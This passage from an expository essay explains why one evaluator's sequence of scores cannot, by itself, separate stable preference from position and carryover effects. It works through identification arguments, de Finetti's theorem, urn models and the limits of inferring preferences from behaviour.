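# Separating carryover effects from stable preference in one stream of human judgments

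## What is being separated when one person judges many things in a row?

When people judge many things in a row, as teachers do when marking essays, their answers depend on the things themselves and may also depend on when each one came up and what came before it. An order effect is any difference in an answer due to an item's place in the sequence or to what preceded it. Stable preference is, roughly, the part of an answer that depends on the item alone. Statisticians, econometricians, psychologists and choice theorists have tried to separate the two. This is hardest when the only evidence is a single stream, meaning the sequence of items shown to one evaluator and her answers in the order she gave them.

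Take an evaluator who scores three essays out of ten. She reads A, then B, then C, and gives them 6, 7 and 8.

Her scores suggest that she prefers C, but judging the essays in sequence could have produced some or all of the difference. If the essays are equally good, each worth a 6 to her, and her standard loosens by one point per essay, she would still write down 6, 7 and 8. B might also have looked better because it followed a weaker essay, and C likewise. If A is worth 6 to her, B 6.5 and C 7.5, and any essay gains half a point when a weaker one came just before it, the scores are again 6, 7 and 8.

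These stories predict different scores if the order changes. Had she read C first, then B, then A, every score would stay the same under the preference story. Under the loosening story, the ranking would reverse, with 6 for C, 7 for B and 8 for A. Under the contrast story, no essay would follow a weaker one, so the half points would disappear and C, B and A would get 7.5, 6.5 and 6. A school that gives C a prize may therefore be rewarding either the best essay or the one read last, and the original three scores are consistent with both.

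### Item value, position, carryover and noise

A simple equation keeps the stories apart. Write x_t for the item in place t of the stream and y_t for the score it gets:

y_t = u(x_t) + p(t) + c(history) + e_t

The term u(x_t) is the item's value to the evaluator. The position effect, p(t), is a change, mainly from learning or fatigue, that depends on how many judgments she has made and not on which ones. Carryover, c(history), is the influence of particular earlier items or answers. Noise, e_t, includes slips of the pen and arbitrary choices between a 7 and an 8, and it averages out to zero. It can still shift the scores of neighbouring essays in the same direction. If her mood lifts over the afternoon for reasons unconnected with the essays, her standard gradually moves with it, which is called slow drift.

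Adding a point to every item value u and subtracting one from every position effect p would change no score, so the split between them is arbitrary without a convention. Setting p(1) = 0, and c = 0 when there is no history, fixes the split. Apart from noise, u(x) is then the score that x would get if it came first.

In the preference story, then, the item values are 6, 7 and 8, and the position effects and carryover are all zero. In the loosening story, every item value is 6 and the position effects are 0, 1 and 2. In the contrast story, the item values are 6, 6.5 and 7.5 and the carryover is 0, 0.5 and 0.5.

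Adding the terms is a simplification, and contrast doesn't fit it well. Contrast depends on both the current essay and the one before it, whereas c(history) adds the same amount to whatever comes next. One can replace c(history) with c(history, x_t), and sometimes one must. But the more freely the extra terms vary with the item, the less definite the meaning of u becomes.

### State

Position, history and mood all affect an evaluator's answers through her state, which is everything about her at a given moment that affects her answer. It includes what she has just read, how tired she is and how well she knows the marking scheme. Each judgment depends on the state and also changes it. We can write this as y_t = f(x_t, s_t), where y_t is her answer, x_t is the item and s_t is her state at place t. Her next state depends on s_t, x_t, y_t and outside events.

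The question "what score does she give B?" is therefore incomplete, because it leaves out her state when she judges B. A full description of the evaluator is a table with a row for each essay and a column for each state she might be in. Her stream of judgments fills in one cell per row, each in a different column.

This table closely resembles a model in choice theory. The standard theory describes a person by a choice function, which gives the alternative she picks from each set A. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, instead describe her by what she picks from each pair (A, f), where the frame f is observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the alternatives but still affects the choice. Their examples include the order of candidates on a ballot and a retailer's default option.

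They also show how ignoring the frame can mislead an observer. Someone who ranks x above y above z might pick the best available option in a good mood and the worst in a bad mood. An observer who pools her choices across moods sees her take x or z from the full set, but never y. Yet she sometimes takes y when offered only x and y, or only y and z. No single ranking can produce this pattern, because her choices from the pairs imply that neither x nor z ranks above y, in which case she should sometimes take y from the full set too. If the observer records her mood at each choice, one ranking explains all of them, provided it is reversed when she is in a bad mood.

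Salant and Rubinstein prove that if the observer cannot see the frame at all, a person whose choices depend on the frame can produce any pattern of multiple choices. Their proof gives each alternative x a hidden frame that makes the person pick x from every set where she has been seen to pick it. Mood and fatigue are mostly hidden like this when only the scores are recorded.

Not every part of the state is a frame, though. If B copied two paragraphs from A, an evaluator who has read A has a good reason to mark B down, and her score should continue to reflect it. Salant and Rubinstein confine their theory to procedural or psychological influences. Someone has to decide which influences those are before trying to separate them from preference, because they can't be identified from the scores.

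### Unlimited data and limited data

An analyst can fail to recover u(B) in two quite different ways, and more data cures only one of them.

Suppose the noise in each score has a standard deviation of one point. The difference between two single scores then has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points (the square root of 2), which is more than the one-point gap between A and B. Even an analyst who knew that position and history had no effect would learn little about that gap from one stream. This is an estimation problem because the data are of the right kind but too few.

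Now imagine 100,000 evaluators exactly like her, all reading A, B and C in that order. Their average scores are 6.00, 7.00 and 8.00, with an error of about 0.003, so estimation is no longer a problem. But the preference, loosening and contrast explanations all fit the scores as well as they did before. This is a failure of identification, and adding more evaluators who read in the same order won't fix it.

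In *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of how econometricians use the term "identification", Lewbel (2018) defines a quantity as identified if the model, together with everything that unlimited data of a given kind would reveal, determines it uniquely. Identification comes logically before estimation, because no method can converge on a quantity that even unlimited data would leave undetermined.

Two models that give every possible data set the same probability are observationally equivalent. *Identification* (Dufour and Hsiao, 2008) defines a function of the unknowns as identifiable if it takes the same value in all observationally equivalent structures, so parts of a model can be identified while others are not. The total u(B) + p(2) + c(A) equals 7 in all three stories, and the large imaginary group of evaluators reveals it. The item value u(B) stays unknown because it is 7, 6 or 6.5 depending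 on the story.

The definition refers to data "of a given kind", so a quantity that can't be identified from scores in one fixed order might be identified from scores in several orders. It also refers to a model. Lewbel insists that identification always requires one, even in a pure experiment, and by "model" he means any assumptions about how the data arise and how someone collected them. We therefore can't say whether the scores 6, 7 and 8 show a preference for C without stating what we assume about position and carryover.

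### Three things that "stable preference" can mean

Even an analyst who had the whole table, with every essay scored in every state, would still have to decide which column, or which mixture of columns, counts as the evaluator's preference. There are at least three reasonable candidates.

The fresh answer is the score an item would get if the evaluator judged it first, starting from a specified state. The average answer is the mean of the scores the item would get across all possible orders of the items. The settled answer is the score the evaluator converges on after practice.

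For the three essays, the fresh and average answers come out as follows (noise aside).

| Story | Fresh answers for A, B, C | Averages over the six orders |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 7, 8 |
| Loosening standard | 6, 6, 6 | 7, 7, 7 |
| Contrast | 6, 6.5, 7.5 | 6, 6.67, 7.83 |

The loosening standard raises every essay's average by one point and doesn't change the differences between essays. Contrast widens those differences slightly, because C benefits whenever it is not first (four of the six orders), while B benefits only when it comes right after A (two of the six). The loosening standard produces no meaningful settled answers, because by the fifth essay everything gets a 10.

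So far the candidates differ on levels but give the same ranking, except for the loosening story, under which there is no ranking to find. But the rankings can differ too. Suppose item X gets 7 fresh and 6 settled, while item Y gets 6 fresh and 8 settled. X might be a clever essay whose trick impresses less once the evaluator has seen a few like it, and Y a dense one that she learns to appreciate. *Preference Discovery*, an economics paper on how people learn their own tastes, describes a case like Y, in which one of its authors had assumed she would dislike celeriac but liked it when she tried it.

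The evaluator prefers X by one point in her fresh answers but Y by two points in her settled answers. The additive equation cannot produce this reversal, because at any given place and after any given history, p(t) and c(history) add the same amount to both items, so the gap between X and Y is always u(X) − u(Y). A reversal requires that experience affect the two items differently.

When scores are averaged over all possible orders, the winner can depend on the number of items in the pile, so the average is not a principled compromise between fresh and settled judgments. Suppose for simplicity that every score is either fresh or settled, and that an item gets a settled score in a share w of the possible orders. Then X averages 7 − w and Y averages 6 + 2w, which are equal when w is one third. If the evaluator needs five judgments to settle, only the last essay in a pile of six gets a settled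 score, so w is one sixth and X wins by 6.83 to 6.33. Adding fourteen essays to the pile raises w to three quarters, and Y wins by 7.5 to 6.25, even though X, Y and the evaluator are unchanged.

### Grounds for the fresh answer

In Salant and Rubinstein's framework, using the fresh answer means holding the frame fixed. They describe a class of people whose complete ordering of the options depends on the frame, and the fresh answer reflects the ordering for one particular frame. Definitions of preference that put each question to a fresh copy of the person also hold the frame fixed.

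An example from Salant and Rubinstein is a good argument for fixing some frame. A person has two orderings, one for the sequence in which alternatives catch her attention and one for how much she likes them. She considers the first n alternatives to catch her attention and picks the one she likes best. If we pool her choices over all values of n, the only relation that explains them ranks a above b when a is ahead on both orderings. Attention and liking enter that relation in the same way, so nobody could tell from it which was her preference.

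It helps to fix n, the number of alternatives a person considers, but the value chosen matters a great deal. Her choices reveal what she likes if she considers everything on offer, but what catches her eye if she considers only one alternative. A fresh evaluator may be closer to the second case, because she has not yet learned what to look for and her first score may reflect whatever was most noticeable about the essay. The framework therefore defines the fresh answer precisely but gives no reason to think it is the right one.

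### Grounds for the settled answer

That reason for distrusting first answers is also the main reason for trusting later ones. The economist Charles Plott gave the classic statement of this idea, which he called the discovered preference hypothesis, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, summarises it as the claim that each person has coherent preferences but may not act on them in unfamiliar tasks, where various biases affect their choices. On this view, a person with enough incentive and experience arrives at considered choices that reflect those stable preferences.

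If that is right, the answer a person settles on is their preference, and their earlier answers are errors made before reaching it. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (2001), in *Discovered preferences and the experimental evidence of violations of expected utility theory*, observe that this hypothesis seems to protect the standard theory of rational choice under risk from contrary experimental evidence, since a defender can always reply that the subjects lacked the opportunity or incentive to learn. Sugden reports that when he and his colleagues gave subjects repeated experience with real incentives, violations of the theory often persisted.

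Persistent violations are compatible with the part of the hypothesis that says answers settle down, but they are evidence against the part that says the settled answers must be coherent.

A person whose choices have settled may still not have found what she would like best. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025), in *A Theory of Preference Discovery*, model people who must give something up to try a new thing. Their choices eventually stabilize, but not necessarily at their true preferences, and they are less likely to learn about items they misjudged at the outset. Someone who is sure she dislikes celeriac can consistently avoid it forever without learning whether she is right. An online experiment published as *Preference discovery* (2025) assigned participants a payoff for each of several fictitious goods, so the researchers knew their true preferences in advance, and gave them initial guesses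 about those payoffs. Participants eventually learned most, but not all, of their preferences, and reversed their choices mainly in the early rounds. This problem is less serious for an evaluator who has to read whatever is next in the pile, because she gives up nothing extra by opening an unpromising essay, although she may still skim it.

The effect of practice is also open to dispute. Chapman and Gneezy (2024) distinguish between discovering a preference, acquiring a taste, and forming a habit, which can change motivation without changing preferences. An evaluator who settles on 8 for Y may have found out what she thought of it, come to like that sort of essay, or fallen into the habit of giving 8s. The 8 is a better measure of what she preferred at the start only if she discovered her preference.

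### Grounds for the average answer

The average answer appeals to people who would rather not favour one state over the others. It counts every order, so no single chance ordering of the items decides the result. The most developed theory of what to do with conflicting choices supports counting every order, but weighs against the idea that no single order should be decisive.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, judge what is good for people whose choices are inconsistent. They pair each set of options with an ancillary condition, a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that a planner acting for the person would treat as irrelevant, such as the time of choice or how the options are presented. They call x unambiguously chosen over y if the person never picks y when x is available, under any ancillary condition. This relation has no cycles, even when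 the person's choices are inconsistent.

Bernheim and Rangel's theory is about choosing from sets, but it also applies to scores if giving one essay a higher score counts as choosing it. One essay is then unambiguously better than another if it scores higher in every order. Averaging preserves all such rankings, because an essay that always scores higher also has the higher average. But X and Y each score higher in some states, so Bernheim and Rangel would leave them unranked, while averaging ranks them. They prove that their criterion is the most discerning one that never overrules a choice, so anyone who ranks X and Y by their averages is overruling some of the evaluator's own answers.

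They openly doubt that conflicts should be settled by majority. One can add conditions at will, as when the pile grew from six essays to twenty, so counting them means little. A rare condition may also be the one in which people decide best, as with an evaluator who is sharpest for twenty minutes after lunch.

They prefer pruning to counting. They would discard choices a person made while mistaken about her options, because her attention or memory failed or because she was slow to learn from experience, and they would look for evidence of the failure outside the choices themselves. For the essays, that might mean dropping scores from before the evaluator understood the marking scheme, or from after she began to skim. Pruning can favour the fresh answer or the settled one, depending on when the failure occurred.

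The separation also depends on which features count as circumstance rather than as part of the item being judged. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would remain if someone else took over the decision. An essay's argument would remain but its place in this evaluator's pile would not, so place is an ancillary condition. They treat hunger differently, as part of the situation the person is choosing for, since a meal is a different experience to someone who has just eaten. If we included every circumstance in the item's description, "B, read second, after A" and "B, read first" would be different items. Order effects would then disappear by definition, but we couldn't learn about B because no item would ever appear twice.

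### Asking the evaluator

One might ask the evaluator which of her answers she stands by. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman took roughly this view in an email exchange that Sugden published. Kahneman wrote that people's choices depend on context, but that they also have views about which context brings out their true self, and tend to favour the one in which they were calm and had time to think.

Kahneman's example is itself an order effect. People often say they would not replace a lost theatre ticket, but they tend to say they would still buy a ticket after losing the same sum in cash. In what he called an informal observation, people who answered the lost-ticket question first often switched to buying when they reached the lost-cash question, while those who answered the lost-cash question first stuck with buying. He took this to mean that people regard the lost-cash answer as the truer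 one.

Bernheim and Rangel see a problem with any appeal of this kind. Choosing between one's own answers is another choice, also made in a particular state, and no choice can justify giving it authority over those answers. An evaluator who reviews her scores at the end of the day is tired and practised, so she might side with her settled answers.

Sometimes she will also have no answer. Kahneman granted that people confronted with their own conflicting answers can be dumbfounded, with no sense that either is closer to what they really want. An evaluator who feels that way about X and Y has a fresh preference for X and a settled preference for Y. There is no further fact about which essay she prefers, so a better analysis of her scores could not recover one.

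## Can the answers alone ever separate preference from order effects?

When an evaluator sees each item once, in a single order, her scores cannot separate her opinion of an item from the effect of its position in the stream. The three explanations of the essay scores 6, 7 and 8 all fit, but simple algebra gives infinitely many others that also fit.

For any function h that gives a number for each place, we can add h(t) to the value of the item in place t and subtract h(t) from the position effect there without changing the sum u(x_t) + p(t), so every score stays the same. The convention p(1) = 0 requires h(1) to be zero but doesn't restrict h at any other place.

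Suppose the evaluator's standard loosens by *a* points with each essay. The position effects are then 0, *a* and 2*a*, so the values of A, B and C must be 6, 7 − *a* and 8 − 2*a*. Every choice of *a* reproduces the scores of 6, 7 and 8 exactly.

| Change in standard per essay | Values of A, B, C | Best essay |
|---|---|---|
| Tightens by 1 | 6, 8, 10 | C |
| None | 6, 7, 8 | C |
| Loosens by 0.5 | 6, 6.5, 7 | C |
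| Loosens by 1 | 6, 6, 6 | All equal |
| Loosens by 2 | 6, 5, 4 | A |

The marking scale helps very little. If every essay must be worth between 0 and 10, a must lie between −1 and 4, but C could still be worth anything from 0 to 10.

If we assume that the standard changes by the same amount each time, B's value is always halfway between A's and C's, so B can't be the sole winner. Without that assumption, B could be the best of the three, because an evaluator who marks the second essay two points too harshly and the third essay one point too generously would also write down 6, 7 and 8 for essays worth 6, 9 and 7.

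Carryover from earlier essays is just as hard to isolate. In a fixed order, the same two essays always precede C, so their influence on C's score looks the same as an effect of being third. Carryover from earlier answers seems easier to isolate, because answers contain noise. If a slip that raises A's score also raises B's, then among many copies of the evaluator, those who overmark A will tend to overmark B. This correlation might reveal carryover. The simplest way to find out is to ask one question repeatedly, which removes the differences between items.

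### One question asked many times

Suppose two evaluators each see the same borderline essay repeatedly and have to say every time whether it should pass. They work in completely different ways.

The urn evaluator starts with no opinion, but each answer she gives makes her more likely to give it again, so her answers come only from carryover and chance. Statisticians model this with a Pólya urn, which here starts with one "yes" ball and one "no" ball. She draws a ball at random, gives that answer, and puts the ball back with another of the same kind.

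The steady evaluator has a fixed probability p of saying yes, and her past answers don't affect the next one. We don't know p, and we treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

How likely is each of them to answer yes, yes, no? The urn evaluator says yes first with probability 1/2. Her urn then holds two yes balls and one no ball, so she says yes again with probability 2/3. It now holds three yes balls and one no ball, so she says no with probability 1/4. Multiplying gives

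1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12.

For the steady evaluator, the probability would be p²(1 − p) if we knew p. Since we don't, we average over all its values:

∫₀¹ p²(1 − p) dp = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12.

The same thing happens with any other sequence. If the urn evaluator gives k yeses and m noes, the numerators for the yeses are 1, 2, …, k and those for the noes are 1, 2, …, m, whatever order they come in. The denominators are always 2, 3, …, k + m + 1. The probability of the sequence is therefore k! m!/(k + m + 1)!, which is also the integral of pᵏ(1 − p)ᵐ over p from 0 to 1. Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2023) stress in *Inferring cumulative advantage from longitudinal records* that each whole sequence has the same probability under both models, so no statistical test can tell which model produced it. The correlation between answers doesn't help either, because it is the same under both models.

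The two models also give the same forecasts. After eight yeses in ten answers, the urn holds nine yes balls and three no balls, so the next answer is yes with probability 3/4. Someone who believes the evaluator is steady combines the ten answers with the initial uncertainty about p and also forecasts 3/4. The eight yeses created the urn's leaning towards yes, whereas for the steady evaluator they are only evidence of a leaning she already had.

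An evaluator's answers can settle without reflecting a stable preference. The share of yes balls in the urn evaluator's urn converges to some number, but that number depends heavily on her first few draws, and before she began it was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If it turns out to be 0.9, an analyst could easily mistake the chance result of her early draws for a firm belief that the essay should pass.

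### De Finetti's theorem

The match between the two evaluators follows from a general theorem. In the urn, the probability of a sequence depends on how many yeses and noes it contains but not on their order. Statisticians call a random sequence with this property exchangeable. In the 1930s, Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence of yes-or-no answers has the same probabilities as the answers of someone with a fixed p, drawn once from some distribution. Some evaluator with a fixed p therefore had to match the urn evaluator, and the calculation above shows that the distribution of p is uniform.

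Urns with other starting contents match other distributions of p. If the urn starts with ten balls of each kind, one extra ball makes little difference, and the matching values of p cluster around one half. Stronger carryover in the urn description therefore corresponds to wider differences in taste among the people in the other description.

The theorem requires a sequence that could go on forever. Suppose an evaluator answers only twice and always contradicts herself, with "yes, no" and "no, yes" equally likely. Reordering her answers changes no probabilities, but no distribution of p can reproduce those probabilities. Any p above zero gives some chance of two yeses, and a p of zero always gives two noes.

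If each person has a fixed p and independent noise, answers to a repeated question can be positively correlated across people or uncorrelated, but never negatively correlated. So if people tend to reverse their previous answer, a fixed p cannot be the whole explanation.

### Twins in both directions

Gelastopoulos and colleagues ask how far the equivalence extends beyond urns. They study success, such as whether some scientists gather more citations because they are more talented or because early luck led to more luck. This problem has the same structure as the evaluator's, with talent in place of stable preference and the influence of past results in place of carryover.

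In a talent model, Y_n = f(T, X_n), where Y_n is the nth result, T is a fixed trait, and the X_n are independent pieces of luck. A purely path-dependent model has no trait, and each result depends on luck and the earlier results, so Y_n = g_n(Y_1, …, Y_{n−1}, X_n).

Two scores for the same essay illustrate how a stable-preference model and a carryover model can produce the same pattern of scores. In the stable-preference model, the evaluator has a lasting opinion of the essay, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 6 and variance 1. Each time she scores the essay, she adds independent noise with variance 1. Each score has variance 2, and the two scores have a correlation of one half because they share the same opinion.

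An evaluator with no lasting opinion can produce the same distribution of scores. Her first score is random, with mean 6 and variance 2. Her second is centred halfway between 6 and her first score, with independent noise of variance 1.5. The two scores are jointly normal and have the same means, variances and correlation as before, which fully determine their distribution.

The evaluator with no opinion can imitate one with a lasting opinion indefinitely. After n scores, she draws the next one from a normal distribution with mean (6 + the sum of her earlier scores)/(n + 1) and variance 1 + 1/(n + 1). If she has given the essay 8 and 7, her next score has mean 7 and variance 4/3. A statistician would use the same mean and variance to forecast the next score of someone with a lasting opinion. In the path-dependent model, this forecasting rule describes how her earlier scores cause the next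 one.

The same method proves that every talent model has an observationally equivalent model that is purely path-dependent. The path-dependent model draws its first result at random from the original model's distribution of first results. It then draws each later result from the original model's distribution for that result, given all the earlier ones. Each result therefore depends only on earlier results and a new random draw. The proof doesn't require the original model to have a fixed trait, so it works for any process.

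A path-dependent process has a talent twin, a model with a fixed trait and independent luck that produces the same distribution of results, exactly when the process is exchangeable, meaning that reordering the results doesn't change their probability. Any process with a talent twin must be exchangeable because the twin draws each result separately from one distribution, so order cannot matter. The converse is de Finetti's theorem, which covers numerical scores as well as yes-or-no answers. An evaluator whose scores for the same essay gradually rise from one reading to the next therefore has no talent twin.

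But the restriction disappears if the effect of the trait can vary with time. Gelastopoulos and colleagues prove that a time-varying talent model, Y_n = f_n(T, X_n), can mimic any process, even without the luck term X_n, because T can encode the whole sequence of answers. For example, if the answers look like tosses of a fair coin, T can be a number drawn at random between 0 and 1, with the nth digit of its binary expansion giving the nth answer. T then determines every answer before the first is given, even though the sequence looks random. The general proof does the same for any distribution of answers.

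People would not normally call such a T a preference, and Gelastopoulos and colleagues warn that it need not behave like talent in any ordinary sense. A preference whose effect changes from one occasion to the next is not stable in the sense used here either. The proof still matters because position effects can make f_n vary with n. An analyst who lets position effects differ freely from person to person can attribute any apparent carryover to them. If carryover can take any form, it can likewise account for any apparent preference.

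Mixtures of the two models fit equally well. If all of a person's answers come from the trait-based model with some probability, and otherwise from the path-dependent model that predicts the same distribution, the records have that distribution whatever the probability is. The records would therefore support a claim that stable preference accounts for 60% of the pattern no more than a claim of 10% or 90%.

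### Accidents, contagion and proneness

The problem first arose in the statistics of accidents. When some workers have many accidents and others have none, each accident may make the next one more likely, or some workers may have been more accident-prone from the start. Gelastopoulos and colleagues credit the statisticians Greenwood and Yule with introducing a model in 1920 in which a person's accident rate rises by a fixed amount after every accident.

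Statisticians later realised that this model predicts the same distribution of accident totals as one in which each worker has a constant personal rate. Looking at when the accidents happened doesn't always distinguish the two models either. Ove Lundberg showed in 1940 that if the contagion fades in a certain way over time, both models predict the same distribution of entire accident histories.

Gelastopoulos and colleagues add that Greenwood and Yule's original model, in which the effect of past accidents does not fade, also produces the same data as a model without contagion. In that second model, each worker has a personal accident rate that grows exponentially over time but does not respond to accidents. A rising accident rate therefore does not prove contagion, and rising scores do not prove that one essay influenced the next.

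### Breaking the tie

These theorems all concern passive records, in which an observer writes down what happens without interfering. The two models make different predictions once an experimenter interferes. Suppose the experimenter tosses a coin to decide the evaluator's first answer, and she has to say yes. If a forced answer has the same effect as a free one, the urn evaluator now has two yes balls out of three, so she says yes next with probability 2/3. The steady evaluator's probability of saying yes next is still 1/2, because her forced answer gives no information about p. If both had chosen yes freely, the probability would have been 2/3 for each.

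Gelastopoulos and colleagues therefore regard experiments and natural experiments as the main solution. Researchers can run the same process several times from identical starting conditions, as the MusicLab experiment did with song downloads, or compare people who narrowly won a prize with people who narrowly missed it. Without such evidence, they write, researchers need additional assumptions and should state them openly and ground them in theory.

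They also consider parsimony, which favors the simpler of two explanations. In the path-dependent twin of the essay example, the variance of the noise has to shrink at a precise rate, from 2 for the first score to 1.5 for the second and 1.33 for the third, and carryover doesn't explain why. In the talent model the shrinkage needs no separate explanation, because we learn more about a fixed opinion from each score and so are less uncertain about the next. In 2023 they thought this might sometimes justify preferring the talent model.

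In the published version, *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* (2025), Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt are more sceptical. They argue that simplicity favours the fixed-trait model only if real data are exchangeable, a pattern that model explains easily. Its carryover twin then has to reproduce an exact symmetry, which looks contrived. If the data are not exchangeable, neither model fits exactly, and a rough version of the carryover model may do as well as a rough version of the trait model.

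Sociologists disagree about whether adults have settled dispositions, with answers that fluctuate around a fixed personal baseline, or keep updating their views in response to experience. Earlier analyses of surveys that questioned the same people repeatedly favoured settled dispositions, but they assumed that updating depends only on recent attitudes. In one of their tests, which uses data on attitudes, Gelastopoulos and colleagues show that updating fits exactly as well as a fixed baseline if each answer is drawn towards the average of all the person's earlier answers, with noise that shrinks at the right rate.

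They then checked for exchangeability in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running American survey. They counted runs, or unbroken stretches of similar answers. The sequence yes, yes, yes, no, no, no has two runs, while yes, no, yes, no, yes, no has six. If order doesn't matter, shuffling each person's answers should leave the number of runs about the same. The real data had fewer runs than any of 10,000 shuffled versions, so answers close together in time were more alike than answers far apart. The test also rejected exchangeability at the 0.001 level for each of the 25 attitude questions with enough respondents to test separately.

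The failure of exchangeability is good evidence against a fixed baseline with independent noise, but much weaker evidence about what should replace it. Carryover from one answer to the next would make neighbouring answers similar, but so would a slow change in a person's circumstances or mood, even if no answer influenced another. Gelastopoulos and colleagues say that the failure doesn't rule out traits, since a trait whose effect varies with time need not produce exchangeable data.

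A more modest aim is to find the least that stable preference and carryover each contribute to differences between people. If a trait fixed before the first answer, such as an evaluator's training, reliably goes with higher scores, the differences cannot all come from carryover. They also cannot all come from fixed traits if a random event early in the stream has lasting effects. Both methods need information besides the answers, and neither can determine how to divide the rest of the differences between the two sources.

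### What one stream leaves out

The theorems also assume that we know the probability of every possible sequence. Estimating those probabilities would in practice require data from an enormous number of similar people, but an analyst with one evaluator has only one sequence.

Suppose the urn evaluator keeps answering forever and her share of yeses converges to 0.7. By de Finetti's theorem, her stream is then statistically the same as a series of tosses of a coin that lands yes 70% of the time. The correlation that earlier seemed a possible sign of carryover exists only across evaluators, because those who say yes early tend to end up with a higher share of yeses in their urns. Even long stretches of her own answers show no sign of it. The analyst learns the number 0.7 but cannot tell whether she always had that tendency or acquired it by answering, or how many balls her urn held at the start.

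A single stream can still provide evidence that order matters. Suppose someone answers the same question ten times, with five yeses followed by five noes. There are 252 ways to arrange five yeses and five noes, and only two keep the yeses together and the noes together. If the answers were exchangeable, such a clean split would occur less than 1% of the time. The analyst would have good reason to think something changed, but the cause could be learning, fatigue, mood or the earlier answers.

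Even this check fails when each item appears only once and someone chose the order, because a steady rise in the ratings may only mean that the essays were arranged from worst to best.

### Would simplicity settle it?

The difficulties so far have come from a shortage of evidence. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour would not be enough to determine their preferences. They write about inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of AI that tries to infer what people want from what they do. Most of its methods assume that people pursue their goals well, apart from random errors. Because people also make systematic mistakes, Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens without that assumption.

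They model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function is how much she values each action in each situation. The planner turns those values into behaviour, and includes all her biases, habits and lapses. The observer knows her policy, which is what she would do in every situation, and wants to infer the reward function and planner from it. A situation can include everything that has happened so far, so the policy covers her answer to every item after every possible history. In the essay case, the observer has the whole table of essays and states.

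This still places no limit on what she might want. Any reward function is compatible with the observed behaviour, because a planner could ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call this part of their proof trivial, but they use an earlier theorem to show a less trivial practical consequence. Whatever someone does on her behalf, some reward function consistent with all her behaviour makes the resulting loss at least half the worst possible loss.

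Most people would reply that these explanations are absurd and that a sensible observer should choose the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore look at three absurd explanations that are also very simple. Applied to the essays, they are as follows:

- The evaluator wants nothing, and writes these scores out of habit.
- She wants to give exactly the scores she gives, including a 7 for B when it comes second after A, and she succeeds perfectly.
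- She wants to avoid giving exactly those scores, and she fails perfectly.

They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation that yields her behaviour also gives us a program for that behaviour, since we only have to apply the planner to the reward. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. Each absurd explanation consists of that description plus a line or two of code, so all three are close to the minimum. The result holds for any programming language that expresses a few basic operations briefly, although someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation took a single character.

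Reversing an explanation also barely lengthens it. If the sensible explanation is that she values good essays and makes certain mistakes, there is another of nearly the same length in which she values bad essays and makes the opposite mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann also believe, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is considerably longer than the absurd ones, so favoring simplicity would select the wrong answer. They argue that a sensible explanation has to specify the size of each bias in each setting. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine, and an adequate explanation would have to include such details. It would also have to define what counts as a mistake, and people disagree about that between cultures, within them, and even with themselves.

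The claim is plausible, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on it. Even if the absurd explanations are only about as short as the sensible one, we can't use simplicity to choose between them.

Asking the person what she values doesn't solve the problem, because her reply depends on her state when she gives it, as Bernheim and Rangel also recognized. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that something as trivial as the order of the questions can change people's judgments of their own values.

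### What modest assumptions can do

Armstrong and Mindermann give the main reply to their own argument. People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and those judgments often agree. Behaviour and simplicity are not enough to produce such agreement, so people must share further assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a small set of them, together with plenty of data, would determine the rest.

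They illustrate one approach with a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and has to decide whether to call Bob's bet or fold. She calls. Perhaps she wants his money and thinks, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by losing, and thinks, based on his confident manner, that his hand is even better. She would reason differently in each case, so an observer who could inspect her reasoning might learn which she wanted. But the observer would still have to assume that the part of her reasoning that seems to represent the cards really does.

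The gap that Armstrong and Mindermann describe concerns what a person really wants. It doesn't affect her fresh and average answers, which an observer who had the whole table could read directly from it. It also doesn't affect her settled answer if her scores converge.

For the essays, the normative assumptions could be very modest. We might assume that the evaluator is trying to follow the marking scheme, that she gives higher scores to essays she thinks are better, and that an essay's place in the pile is no reason to value it more. Few people would object to these assumptions, and they rule out all three absurd explanations. But every row of the table at the start of this section satisfies them. The evaluator may be an honest marker with a constant standard who thinks C is the best essay, or an equally honest marker whose standard loosens by two points with each essay and who thinks C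 is the worst.

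## Which assumptions let the answers alone say something?

People who were out of work last year are more likely than others to be out of work this year. Unemployment may have made them less employable, or they may have been less employable all along. Heckman (1981) distinguished these explanations in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, and economists still use the distinction. True state dependence is a causal effect of a past choice or outcome on a present one. Heterogeneity means lasting differences between people, which create spurious state dependence by making each person's outcomes similar over time without any causal link between them. For an evaluator, true state dependence is carryover from her own earlier answers.

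Persistence alone does not show whether answers reflect carryover or stable preference. For example, two hypothetical groups of evaluators each say twice whether a borderline essay should pass. In the mixed group, half the people are lenient and say yes with probability 0.8, and the other half are strict and say yes with probability 0.2. Their first answers do not affect their second. In the echo group, everyone tosses a coin for the first answer and then repeats it with probability 0.68. In both groups, 34% of people say yes twice, 34% say no twice, and 16% switch in each direction.

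Any statistic computed from these pairs must therefore be the same for both groups. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (De Paula and Tamer, 2026) defines an index of how much of the variation in yes-or-no choices comes from lasting differences between people, and shows how to calculate it from two choices per person. The index equals 0.36 for both groups, which is correct for the mixed group, but the true figure for the echo group is zero. De Paula and Tamer state that the index assumes there is no state dependence, and that it would attribute any persistence from that source to stable differences.

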